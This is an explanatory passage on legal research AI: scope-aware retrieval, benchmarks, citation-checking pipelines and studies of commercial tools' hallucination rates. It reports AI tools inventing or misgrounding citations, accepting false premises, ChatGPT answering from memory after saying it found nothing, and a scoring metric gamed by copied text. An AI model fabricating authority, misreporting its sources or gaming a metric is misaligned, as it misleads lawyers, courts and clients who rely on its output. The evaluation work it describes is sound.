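Better matching of meaning doesn't help when two texts mean nearly the same thing but only one applies. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents*, describe this problem in Chinese public services, where neighbouring cities issue almost identical notices and a new version of a measure can read much like the one it replaced. Their product, DeepKnown, records each document's issuer, dates, region, intended subjects and replacement, and removes documents that don't apply before ranking the rest. If the wrong date or region only lowered a document's rank, close wording could still bring it back to the top.

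Filtering can also discard the only text that answers the question, for example when the system has recorded the wrong date for a document. The law then appears to have a gap. DeepKnown therefore excludes documents only when it is confident of the recorded details. If too little evidence remains, it relaxes the filters one at a time in a fixed order. A legal tool that relaxes its filters should tell the user, because a decision from another state is useful only if the user knows where it comes from.

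The researchers compared DeepKnown with Google's Gemini File Search, to which they had added no rules about versions or regions. They gave both systems about 73,000 documents and 200 questions. DeepKnown scored 97.7 out of 100, and Gemini File Search scored 88.1. The developers were testing their own product, and the two systems used different language models and search methods, so the filter may account for only part of the gap.

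Fifteen of the Google service's answers scored zero. Six were blank, two had no citation, and seven were wrong despite citing 13 documents each on average. One of the seven gave the allowance for certain new doctoral graduates in a district of Shenzhen as 80,000 yuan, when the source sets it at 200,000. A blank scores the same as a wrong figure, although an official at a service counter would notice the blank. Of the 13 test questions that the documents could answer only in part, DeepKnown got full marks on 11 and the Google service on six.

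### Stating the date and scope of a search

A regulatory answer involves both the date of the law the tool applied and the date its collection was last updated. If the tool gives neither, the user can't spot an amendment made between them. For the broker, a useful note would read, "This search covered part 314 of title 16 of the Code of Federal Regulations as it stood in March 2023. It did not cover state law or agency guidance." The broker would then know that New York's regulation is still unchecked.

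An empty result can prove more about a statute than about a case, because a government can publish a complete list of its Acts, while nobody has a complete list of everything courts have decided. In November 2025, a "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act", which does not exist, came up before a Canadian tribunal. A tool with the province's full statute list could confidently report that there is no such Act. A similarity search alone might cause new confusion, because British Columbia does have a Fraudulent Conveyance Act and a Fraudulent Preference Act. The tool should report that the title is missing and offer these two as possible alternatives, without substituting one unannounced.

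Invented references also reach readers outside the courts. In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would refund part of the roughly 440,000 Australian dollars it had charged the Australian government for a report on automated penalties in the welfare system. The report cited academic work that does not exist and included an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, a legal researcher at the University of Sydney, had noticed the errors. A revised version removed them and disclosed the use of a language model, and the government department said the recommendations had not changed. If the first version had marked which statements lacked a source, the department could have asked for the missing evidence before publishing the report.

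### What regulatory and statutory tests measure

Most tests in this field write each question from a passage, so the question always has an answer. *RIRAG* (Gokhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces one such test, ObliQA, built from 40 documents of Abu Dhabi financial rules. GPT-4 Turbo wrote its 27,869 questions from passages that contain obligations, and a second model filtered out poor matches. Experts from the regulator reviewed 991 of the questions and judged all of them realistic and 87% of the linked passages relevant.

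ObliQA's scoring method, RePASs, compares an answer with the source passages:

score = (E − C + O + 1)/3.

E measures how well the passages support the answer's sentences, C measures how strongly they contradict them, and O is the share of the passages' obligations that the answer covers. None of the three uses the question. Chasandras, Chlapanis and Androutsopoulos (2024) exposed this weakness in *AUEB-Archimedes at RIRAG-2025*. They copied obligation sentences from the retrieved passages and submitted them as answers in a shared task, a competition in which research teams work on the same problem. These answers scored 0.947, compared with 0.859 for human experts. The team's best readable answers scored 0.639.

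The formula is especially unsuited to failed searches. If the search returns the wrong rule, an answer that copies that rule's obligations can still score near the maximum. A refusal that neither matches nor contradicts the passages has zero for E, C and O, so it scores 0.33.

*A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (Zheng, Guha and colleagues, 2025) includes Housing Statute QA, a set of 6,853 yes-or-no questions on housing law in more than 50 American jurisdictions, with about 1.8 million statute passages to search. E5-large-v2, a standard search model, put at least one relevant statute among its first ten results for more than half of the questions. The researchers limited each search to the right jurisdiction and used statutes mostly from 2021, so the test avoids two of the gaps in the table above. It also has no option to decline, and a guess will be right about half the time.

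A second set of 9,297 housing questions looks more promising. The researchers could not identify a supporting statute for these, partly because their collection was incomplete, but each question still has a yes-or-no answer from people who had researched the law. A tool limited to that collection ought to decline many of them, but scoring it against the published answers would count those refusals as errors.

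One regulatory test does include questions that a system should refuse. *FDARxBench* (2026) has more than 17,000 questions on American drug labels.

| Test | Questions | Unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| ObliQA | 27,869 | None, by construction |
| Housing Statute QA, main set | 6,853 | None |
| Legal RAG Bench | 100 | None |
| DeepKnown comparison | 200 | None fully unanswerable; 13 partly answerable |
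| *FDARxBench* | Over 17,000 | Yes, made from templates |

The DeepKnown comparison drew its questions from the 420 answerable items in a published set of 460, leaving out the 40 that would have tested refusal. *FDARxBench* does include refusal questions, which were made by filling in templates and checking that certain keywords are absent from the drug label. Its developers warn that these questions may not cover all the kinds of unanswerable questions people ask.

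A keyword search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the law has no answer, because an exemption can decide a question without sharing any of its words. Franzone and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with answerable questions and removing the supporting passage along with everything on the same topic. For questions from real users, someone has to search the whole collection before labelling a question unanswerable. The reviewers of RegOps-Bench, a set of 231 compliance questions presented in *Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (2026), had a tool for a similar task, which let them search all the rules and add any provision missing from the answer key.

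## Checking citations after the draft is written

A tool that has searched well can still attach the wrong authority to a sentence, so it should check the finished draft before showing it. The briefs in the Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an asylum appeal, contained errors of several kinds for a checker to catch. Unlicensed employees had written them, probably with AI, and no lawyer had read the cases cited. In June 2026 the court suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months, mainly for their lack of candour about the errors. A checker would work through such a brief in this order:

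1. Extract each citation, together with the sentence it supports and any quotation.
2. Look up the volume, reporter and page. The opening brief cited "Eduardo v. Garland, 28 F.4th 742", a case that does not exist, so the check should fail here or at the next step.
3. Compare the case name, court and year with the record found.
4. Open the opinion, at the cited page if the citation gives one.
5. Search for the quotation. The brief attributed to *Kamalthas v. INS* a sentence that the opinion does not contain.
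6. Test whether the opinion supports the sentence. The reply brief cited *Zahedi v. INS* for a holding about affidavits, which the opinion does not discuss.
7. Keep the citation, flag it or remove it.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that a database lookup can expose invented citations and mismatched names, but that detecting the other errors requires the opinion itself. A tool that stops after step 3 would therefore have passed both *Kamalthas* and *Zahedi*.

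For step 7, a sensible rule is to keep a citation that passes every test and flag one that the checker could not finish testing, for example because the opinion was unavailable. The tool should remove a citation that fails a test and mark the gap, but if the citation is to a real case that may hurt the client's argument, the tool should give a warning instead.

### Looking up the citation

CourtListener, the free database of court opinions, has a lookup service for steps 1 to 3. A program can send it up to 64,000 characters of text, and the service returns every case citation it recognises, with any matching decisions from an index of about 18.1 million citations. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* lists five status codes. The last column of the table suggests how a research tool could respond to each.

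| Code | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | The citation matches a decision | Compare the name, court and year |
| 300 | It matches more than one | Use the name to choose |
| 400 | The reporter is unknown, as in "33 Umbrella 422" | Treat as a probable error |
| 404 | The form is valid but nothing matches | Search elsewhere, and flag if still unresolved |
| 429 | The request contained more than 250 citations | Send the rest again |

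A code of 200 means only that some decision starts on that page. In one altered brief, "Boone v. Vinson, 15 F.3d 1338" leads to a real case with a different name, *Cinel v. Connick*. The name comparison has to catch this mismatch without rejecting ordinary abbreviations, such as "FOP Lodge No. 89" where CourtListener has "Fraternal Order of Police Lodge No. 89".

The service does not look up statutes, law journals or short forms such as "id.", which refers to the previous citation. A checker therefore needs another source for legislation and must work out what each short form refers to before testing it.

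### Real cases that a lookup misses

A 404 code does not prove that a case is invented. CourtListener lacked about one in ten of the citations that Liu and colleagues extracted from real appellate briefs, yet Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs the database, estimates that CourtListener holds more than 99.9% of published American precedent. Most of the missing citations were Westlaw or Lexis numbers, which those companies assign to decisions in their own databases. CourtListener may have the same decision without the number.

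Recent cases can cause the same problem. Palin (2026), in *Free Law Project Is Scanning America's Case Law*, explains that the collection digitised from Harvard's law library ends in 2018. About 200 programs copy later opinions from court websites, usually before a printed reporter has given them a volume and page number. About 20 states avoid the delay by issuing their own citations, and Free Law Project is scanning printed volumes to add the remaining ones.

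A failed lookup is stronger evidence that a citation is invented when the tool invents citations more often. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 citations are invented, that none of the 50 has a match, and that the lookup misses 10.2% of the real ones, as it did in the briefs. The lookup then fails for the 50 invented citations and 97 real ones, so about two-thirds of the failures are real citations. If 500 of the 1,000 were invented, only about 9% of the failures would be real. A failed lookup is also strong evidence of invention for a citation to an older volume of the Federal Reporter, because CourtListener holds so much published precedent, but weak evidence for a Westlaw number.

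The lookup can also fail because of how the checker phrases the query. In a test run that Liu and colleagues reproduce, GPT-5 looked up "130 S. Ct. 608" and found nothing, because the case, *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, starts at page 599 and 608 was the cited page. It then found the opinion and both quotations, but CourtListener's copy had no page numbers, so GPT-5 left the page reference unresolved instead of calling it wrong.

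Paid databases fill many of the gaps, but Liu and colleagues cite charges of up to $100 per query, which many people without lawyers cannot afford. These databases are also incomplete. McAlister (2021), in *Missing Decisions*, found that in most federal circuits at least a quarter of the decisions resolving appeals on the merits were missing from both Westlaw and Lexis. Most of these were unpublished, but precedents can be missing too. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Dark Law* (2019) reported that Westlaw lacked three precedential Michigan decisions on protection orders, an omission corrected a week later. Canada's free database, CanLII, has nearly complete coverage of recent decisions, but its operator does not allow automated agents to use it.

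When a lookup fails, the Texas State Law Library's *Legal FAQs* recommends searching for the case name alone, then for the citation without the names, and then trying the printed reporter or the clerk of the court. A tool can run the two searches itself and list the remaining steps for the user.

### Invented citations inside legal databases

The opposite error is to accept an invented case because its name or citation appears in a database. Courts quote invented citations when they sanction the people who filed them, and publishers then add those opinions to their databases. In 2023, Westlaw and Lexis briefly carried the text of the fake *Varghese* opinion, then replaced it with an image that has no searchable text or working links. According to UNC Law Library, both companies now also leave suspect citations in such decisions unlinked. Both have still occasionally linked an invented case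 to the real one at the same volume and page. In June 2026, Lexis was introducing a change meant to prevent this.

A mention of a citation therefore doesn't prove that the case exists. In another of the reproduced runs, GPT-5 could not find "2006 WL 644442" on CourtListener, so it searched the web, found a federal court document that cited the same number, and accepted it. It was right, but the same method could confirm the fake citation "Eduardo v. Garland, 28 F.4th 742", which appeared in two briefs from the suspended lawyers' firm and now also appears in the Ninth Circuit's order. A checker should accept a citation only when it finds the decision's own record, or at least a court relying on the case rather than discussing it as a fake. Mentions that predate chatbots are safer evidence than recent ones.

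### LePhantomCite

Liu and colleagues at Princeton built a benchmark, LePhantomCite, to measure how well AI agents carry out the whole check. Of its 1,300 short excerpts, 1,000 come from the same appellate briefs, with planted errors of the five types described earlier. The other 300 are statements of holdings that language models wrote for the study by Dahl and colleagues, and Liu's team verified them on Westlaw.

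The researchers tested five models on 390 of the excerpts, with and without tools. With tools, a model could take up to 30 steps, each using one of eight actions, such as looking up a citation, searching the web or searching within an opinion. After each step it updated a list of the citations, quotations and holdings in the excerpt, marking each as correct, hallucinated or pending. The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8.

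The table gives the agent's results with tools, as reported in the October 2026 version of the paper. Precision is the share of flagged passages that were wrong, and recall is the share of errors that the agent flagged. All figures are percentages.

| Agent | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall on wrong pincites | Recall on misrepresented content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1 | 62.8 | 68.8 | 3.6 | 66.4 |
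| GPT-5 | 40.8 | 84.4 | 55.0 | 52.8 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9 | 65.0 | 40.0 | 50.9 | 48.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.1 | 55.1 | 30.5 | 26.4 | 51.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9 | 66.9 | 27.0 | 18.9 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0 | 41.1 | 18.6 | 18.9 | 45.8 |

The paper's abstract gives only recall and F1 for GPT-5, but a reader can recover the precision P from them. Since F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where R is recall,

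P = (F1 × R)/(2R − F1) = (0.550 × 0.844)/(1.688 − 0.550) = 0.408.

This matches the figure in the table. About 59 of every 100 passages that GPT-5 flagged therefore contained no error. For every 100 errors, it found 84 and raised about 122 false alarms.

A smaller proportion of flags would be correct in a carefully written brief. The dataset contains 1,107 errors in 1,300 excerpts, so the 390 test excerpts should contain about 330. At the published rates, GPT-5 found about 280 of them and raised about 400 false alarms, or roughly one per excerpt. If errors were a tenth as common and the number of false alarms stayed the same, only about one flag in 15 would be correct. A lawyer who sees that many false alarms may start to ignore the flags.

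Only about a twelfth of GPT-5's estimated false alarms were correct citations that CourtListener lacked. Claude Code flagged 14 such citations, compared with GPT-5's 33, partly because it searched for the content of the opinion instead of the missing citation number. That method can find the case but doesn't check whether the citation number is correct.

The choice between the two agents depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm. For every 100 errors, GPT-5 misses about 16 and raises 122 false alarms, while Claude Code misses 37 and raises 20. If each false alarm leads to one unnecessary review and each missed error is as bad as k such reviews, GPT-5 is the better choice once k exceeds about 4.8.

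GPT-5 caught every invented citation in the test, but these were unusually easy to catch because the researchers used reporters that do not exist. A lookup service can reject such a reporter without searching for the case. When chatbots invent citations, they typically use real reporters, as in "28 F.4th 742", and the result can look just like a real citation that is missing from the database.

Wrong pincites were the hardest category for most of the agents. About a fifth of the opinions they retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, and without page numbers no reader can tell whether a passage is on page 511 or page 514. The 52.8% estimate for GPT-5 is also uncertain by about 16 percentage points either way.

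Thorough checking takes many steps. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, although half of the excerpts contained no more than two case citations. A full brief could therefore require hundreds. GPT-5 reached the 30-step limit in 29.5% of the excerpts, and running out of steps accounted for 36.7% of the errors it missed. It also wasted steps by looking up the same citation more than once in 39.7% of excerpts, which ordinary software could prevent by storing each result.

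### Whether the opinion supports the sentence

Even when models can read the cited text, they miss some kinds of unsupported citations much more often than others. Verma took real citations from court opinions and briefs, replaced some with citations to unrelated cases, and changed only the page number in others. The models then read the text at the new citation and judged whether it supported the sentence. In results published in August 2026, 14 model configurations caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases. They caught 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs, because they often accepted a page that covered the same topic but didn't support the sentence.

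| Model | Wrong pages caught: opinions | Correct citations flagged: opinions | Wrong pages caught: briefs | Correct citations flagged: briefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |

When told to check that the cited page itself supported the sentence, the models caught a larger share of wrong pages, by 10 to 28 percentage points in opinions and 7 to 36 in briefs, but they also flagged more correct citations. Perfect scores may not be possible, because a neighbouring page sometimes supports the sentence too. Three legal analysts labelled a small sample and agreed with the intended labels 84% to 88% of the time.

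Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave models the whole opinion instead of one page. Their benchmark, PARCEL, contains 3,396 short claims about 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court, written in the style of the parenthetical summaries used in CaseHOLD. The decisions support about a quarter of the claims and refute half, for instance because the claim reverses the outcome or attributes the majority's holding to a dissent. For the remaining quarter, the right answer is "not found", because the claim adds something that isn't in the decision, such as the length of a defendant's sentence or a precedent.

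The main risk is that a checker marks an unsupported claim as supported. Demir and Canbaz call the frequency of this error the false entailment rate. The table gives this rate for all unsupported claims, then separately for refuted and "not found" claims.

| Model | Accuracy | False entailment: all | Refuted | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.97 | 3.47% | 3.37% | 3.67% |
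| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.95 | 4.36% | 2.41% | 8.25% |
| GLM 4.7 | 0.94 | 3.97% | 1.18% | 9.55% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.93 | 6.17% | 2.95% | 12.60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.90 | 8.96% | 6.73% | 13.43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.90 | 9.98% | 9.14% | 11.66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 19.21% | 4.42% | 48.76% |

Every model accepted "not found" claims more often than refuted ones, with average rates of 15.4% and 4.3%. A reversed outcome conflicts with a particular sentence in the opinion, but a model has to rule out every sentence to establish that a point is absent. Claims that added a precedent the decision never cites were the hardest. Average accuracy on them was 72%, and Llama got only 24% right.

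Gemini 3 Flash Preview's top score may be inflated. Demir and Canbaz used that model to extract the sample claims from real briefs, and apparently also to write the test claims, which may have given it an advantage in judging them.

Some of the mistakes came from relying on accurate legal knowledge that was not in the cited decision. One decision referred only to a violation of section 600(2)(a) of New York's Vehicle and Traffic Law. The test claim described the offence as leaving the scene of a personal injury accident, which is accurate, but the decision does not say so. At least six of the seven models wrongly accepted claims like this as supported. The best correction here is to keep the description and cite the statute for it.

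Using several models reduces these errors, as the agreement gate did for choosing holdings. Only eight of the 3,396 claims were misjudged by all seven models, so a tool that accepted a claim only when all seven judged it supported would make very few false acceptances. It would also have to process every opinion seven times. Each model rejected 2.2% of the supported claims on average, so the tool could wrongly flag up to about 15% of them.

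### Replacing a citation that fails

Asking the model for another authority after a citation fails a check may not help, because the model may have invented the citation when no authority supports the sentence. In *LNU*, one of the lawyers asked the court to replace "Eduardo v. Garland" with *Udo v. Garland* and "Lay v. Holder" with *Lai v. Holder*. Both replacements are real cases, so they would pass a lookup. But *Udo* does not discuss using reports on a country's conditions to corroborate an applicant's fear, the main point for which the brief had cited "Eduardo". The lawyer also reworded one of the sentences to suit *Lai*, but that case does not discuss the weight of testimony from absent witnesses. The correction replaced two fabricated authorities with misgrounded citations, which are harder to spot.

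Repeated attempts also give the checker more chances to make a mistake. Suppose no authority supports the sentence and the checker wrongly accepts 15.4% of unsupported citations, the PARCEL average for "not found" claims. If its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of five replacements is 1 − 0.846^5, or 57%. A tool that keeps trying citations until one passes will therefore often finish with a wrong citation that the checker has approved.

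People make the same mistake. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a trademark dispute, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, in which a lawyer had to explain a brief containing false citations. The lawyer's explanation contained more false citations, as did a later brief.

Access to a lookup tool helps if the model acts on the results. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) let models test the web links in their own answers and replace those that failed. The share of GPT-5.1's links that did not work fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. The share for the much smaller GPT-5 nano was still 7.5%, because the model kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, sometimes for as many as 14 rounds. These figures measure only whether a page exists, so a working link could still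 lead to a page that does not support the claim.

Changing the sentence to fit the source is often safer than finding a new source to fit the sentence. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares three ways of handling the 3,014 claims that a checker marked for repair, out of 7,926 in 916 answers. Deleting them all left 62.0% of the original claims. Substituting text from the source where possible kept 71.6%, and letting a model rewrite them first kept 79.3%. But only 913 of the 1,686 proposed rewrites passed the final check, and a tool without that check would have shown the user the other 773.

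A legal research tool could combine these results by running one new search for a failed citation, without asking the model to recall a case. Any authority it finds should go through all seven steps, including the check that it supports the sentence. If none passes, the tool can narrow the sentence to what the sources support, or mark the gap for the user.

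## How often legal research products and chatbots invent or misuse authority

In 2023 the legal technology company Casetext promised something close to abstention, advertising controls that required its assistant, CoCounsel, to answer from known, reliable sources "or not to answer at all". In a separate post, Casetext described checking thousands of test queries and screening for potential inaccuracies before users could see them. Thomson Reuters bought Casetext for $650 million and in November 2023 launched its own tool, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024), work on that tool began before the purchase, though it "leverages innovation in Casetext".

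Other promises sounded stronger but covered fewer kinds of error. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which meant only that each link led to a real document. As *Hallucination-Free?* points out, a tool could keep that promise by linking every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education*. Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, said in February 2024 that RAG reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero", but his full remark, reported in LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), was about made-up case names and statutes.

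Neither company's promise ruled out misgrounded citations, and neither came with published test results.

### The Stanford questions

*Hallucination-Free?*, by researchers mostly at Stanford, was the first systematic test of these claims. It appeared in a journal in 2025, but the researchers ran every query between March and May 2024, so its figures are for earlier versions of the products.

The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly on 22 March 2024, before the evaluation, so they could not later choose the questions on which the tools did badly. They reworded a few during testing to draw out a factual answer, but leaving those out made little difference to the results.

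| Category | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | Define the "moral wrong doctrine" |
| Jurisdiction or date | 70 | The Sixth Circuit question about disability and commuting |
| False premise | 22 | Find a case making it theft to absorb sunlight bound for solar panels |
| Factual recall | 30 | Name the judge who wrote a particular 1994 opinion |

The researchers put the questions to three commercial tools: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only Thomson Reuters' practice guides. For comparison, they put the same questions to GPT-4 without search. Their prompt told GPT-4 to cite case law and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", so the test is weak evidence of how often GPT-4 would have declined to answer without those instructions.

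People with legal training graded every response by hand. They labelled a response hallucinated if it contained any false statement or cited a source that did not support the point, accurate if it was correct and had valid citations for its main propositions, and incomplete if it was a refusal or was correct but had no citation. A correct answer to only part of the question still counted as correct. Another grader independently labelled 48 of the responses and agreed with the original labels 85% of the time.

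### Fewer errors or fewer answers

The GPT-4 figures in the table of results come from AI for Lawyers' *Trust But Verify*, a newsletter summary of the study. The last column is calculated from the others and excludes incomplete responses.

| Tool and test date | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI, March–April 2024 | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
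| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, May 2024 | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI, March–April 2024 | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4, March–April 2024 | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often, but Lexis+ AI gave more than three times as many accurate answers. Ask Practical Law AI kept its error rate low by answering much less.

Ask Practical Law AI's abstentions improved the reliability of its remaining answers no more than withholding GPT-4's answers at random would have. Randomly withholding 60% of GPT-4's complete answers would leave about 20% of the questions with an accurate answer and 17% with a hallucinated one, which are Ask Practical Law AI's scores. Westlaw's tool was only slightly better than GPT-4 by this measure. Only Lexis+ AI did much better. Withholding GPT-4's answers at random until it answered as often as Lexis+ AI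 would leave 38% of questions with a hallucinated answer, against 17% for Lexis+ AI.

This comparison counts every incomplete response as a failure to answer, although some contained a correct statement without a source. If all of Westlaw's incomplete responses were correct but unsourced, the error rate among its substantive answers would be 33% instead of 44%. The researchers attribute Ask Practical Law AI's many incomplete responses to its small collection. If so, the tool mostly failed to answer when its practice guides did not cover a topic, and those failures have little to do with how likely it was to misstate a guide that did.

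Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) cites an earlier study by Dahl and colleagues in which general chatbots hallucinated on 58% to 82% of legal queries. That study used different questions, so the 43% for GPT-4 should not be read as progress.

### Long answers and misread cases

Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI. A response counted as hallucinated if it contained even one false sentence, so longer answers were more likely to be counted. If Lexis+ AI had written 350 words at the same error rate per word, about 31% of its complete answers would have contained a hallucination. For Westlaw, 44% did, so length explains less than half of the gap between the two products.

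The researchers also looked for likely causes by comparing the hallucinated responses with the documents each tool had retrieved. A response could have more than one cause.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The authority did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The tool reasoned wrongly from its sources | 28% | 61% | 49% |
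| The tool agreed with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about the moral wrong doctrine, which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source that defines the unrelated term moral turpitude. Checking whether the retrieved passages answered the question might have prevented this error. Westlaw more often retrieved useful material but misinterpreted it. It incorrectly described *Robers v. United States* as holding that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the money, when the Supreme Court had held the opposite. State courts cannot reverse the US Supreme Court on federal law, but Westlaw also reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had done so.

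A tool with Westlaw's pattern of errors would gain more from checking each drafted sentence against the opinion it cites than from declining to answer after a poor search. One Westlaw answer about the online game *Second Life* included the claim that a court had recognised players' intellectual property rights. The cited passage described an announcement by the company that ran the game, so a reader could have caught the mistake by comparing the two.

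### Questions with a false premise

Accuracy was highest on the 22 questions based on a false premise about the law. Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and GPT-4 often corrected the user. For example, when asked for a case showing that negligent government action can violate due process rights, Lexis+ AI replied that intentional interference can do so but negligence cannot, and cited cases for both points. Ask Practical Law AI seldom hallucinated on these questions because it refused nearly all of them.

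Refusals that mentioned finding no sources earned credit only in this category. The same reply counted as incomplete on the other 180 questions, so the two sets of scores are hard to compare. This category also has only 22 questions, so each one accounts for about 4.5 percentage points.

The study's best-known false premise comes from a question the researchers asked before creating the dataset, and it is not among the 22. They asked Ask Practical Law AI why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the decision that legalised same-sex marriage nationally. She had joined the majority, but the tool accepted the premise and attributed her supposed dissent to her views on international copyright. LawSites reports that Greg Lambert, a law firm's head of knowledge services, then put the question to Westlaw's tool, which answered that she had not dissented.

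### The dispute over the product tested

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, the closer rival to Lexis+ AI. Daniel Ho, a co-author, told LawSites that Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool.

In Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial*, Emily Colbert, who managed the Practical Law products, replied that the company had designed Ask Practical Law AI to decline questions outside its source content, as many of the study's questions were. This is a fair defence of the refusals, but it does not explain the errors on questions the tool did answer. The researchers also quote marketing that promised lawyers accurate answers from Practical Law "across all major practice areas". Colbert added that the company had provided access to the Westlaw tool in the days before publication, but the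 researchers say they got access after the release.

The researchers tested the Westlaw tool within days and added it to the study. It hallucinated nearly twice as often as the product that Thomson Reuters had called the wrong one to test. In a further reply, Thomson Reuters said the tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests "based on how our customers use it". In those tests, two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn, who wrote the reply, suggested that the Stanford questions included types that customers rarely or never ask, and conceded that the product could be more explicit about its limits.

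The Stanford researchers agree that their questions were harder than average. They chose areas where research matters most, such as conflicts between courts and recent changes in the law, and they do not offer 33% as the error rate for everyday use. But the choice of questions would have to explain a very large difference between the two sets of results, because Westlaw would have scored only 67% on the Stanford questions even if every incomplete answer had counted as accurate. Thomson Reuters did not publish its questions or grades with the reply, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from easier questions or more lenient grading.

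The argument was partly about what counts as a hallucination. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) proposed using "errors" or "inaccuracies" instead, because many people define a hallucination narrowly as a fabrication. Under that definition, his "nearly zero" claim could have been roughly true of a tool that was wrong a third of the time.

Jeffrey Pfeifer, LexisNexis' chief product officer, told LawSites that the company's own analysis showed a much lower rate of hallucination and that an upgrade in late April had addressed many of the problems. But LexisNexis also used the study to advertise its lead over Ask Practical Law AI in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses at More Than Three*, though much of that lead came from Ask Practical Law AI's refusals to answer.

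### Three legal products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have both released newer tools since the Stanford tests. A single brief, such as the CoCounsel draft in *Farris*, isn't enough to estimate those tools' error rates.

The next large comparison was *VLAIR* (2025), published that October by Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI products. It covers ChatGPT and three legal research products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Six named law firms and other consortium members helped supply 200 questions about American law with reference answers. Vals AI later dropped one question because it named the wrong jurisdiction. The products answered in July 2025. Lawyers from an American firm answered the same questions and could use any research tool except generative AI.

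At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each response without knowing who or what had written it. They used three criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Full marks | No marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | Correct, with at most minor omissions | No response, or a substantively wrong one |
| Authoritativeness | 40% | Cites the sources in the reference answer | No citations, or none that support the answer |
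| Appropriateness | 10% | Clear enough to send to a client at once | No response, or one needing a major rewrite |

The four AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. Counsel Stack came first on every criterion. ChatGPT scored 80% on accuracy, the same as the average for the legal products, but the legal products averaged six points higher on sources.

The lawyers scored lower partly because their answers were short and often omitted details in the reference answers. They received fewer zeros than the AI products and did better when a question depended on context. One question asked whether California law gives a remedy when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers recognised these as terms used in securities sales and got full marks. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, in some cases because they treated it as a question about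 real estate.

Every participant except ChatGPT also did much worse on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction. The results probably understate the difficulty, because every question came with an instruction on where to look, such as "Search California primary law".

### How Vals scored a gap

The products rarely declined to answer. Midpage and ChatGPT each reported eight times that they could not find the right documents, Alexi did so twice, and Counsel Stack never did. Separately, Counsel Stack failed to respond four times and Midpage three times for technical reasons.

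The scoring did little to reward declining more often, because a wrong answer could score higher than a refusal. A plain refusal could score at most 10%, for being clear. An answer with the wrong conclusion could score 23% if it was clearly written and included one expected citation and one that did not support the answer. It would receive a third of the marks for authoritativeness and all the marks for appropriateness.

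In practice, the graders sometimes gave partial marks for a good explanation of why the product could not answer. ChatGPT gained most from this, because it would say it could not find a judgment or law and then answer from its training anyway. In a legal brief, that is riskier than declining, since the reader may keep the answer and drop the warning. ChatGPT declined more cleanly when asked for the 2025–2026 limits on political donations, and suggested checking the Federal Election Commission's website. It received half a point on average, and Vals could not explain why.

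The dropped question named the wrong jurisdiction, so it accidentally tested how the products handle false premises. Three of the four products identified the error and answered under the right law, as did the lawyers. Excluding the question was fair because Vals had not meant to mislead anyone, but it left out a result that is important to users who start from a mistake.
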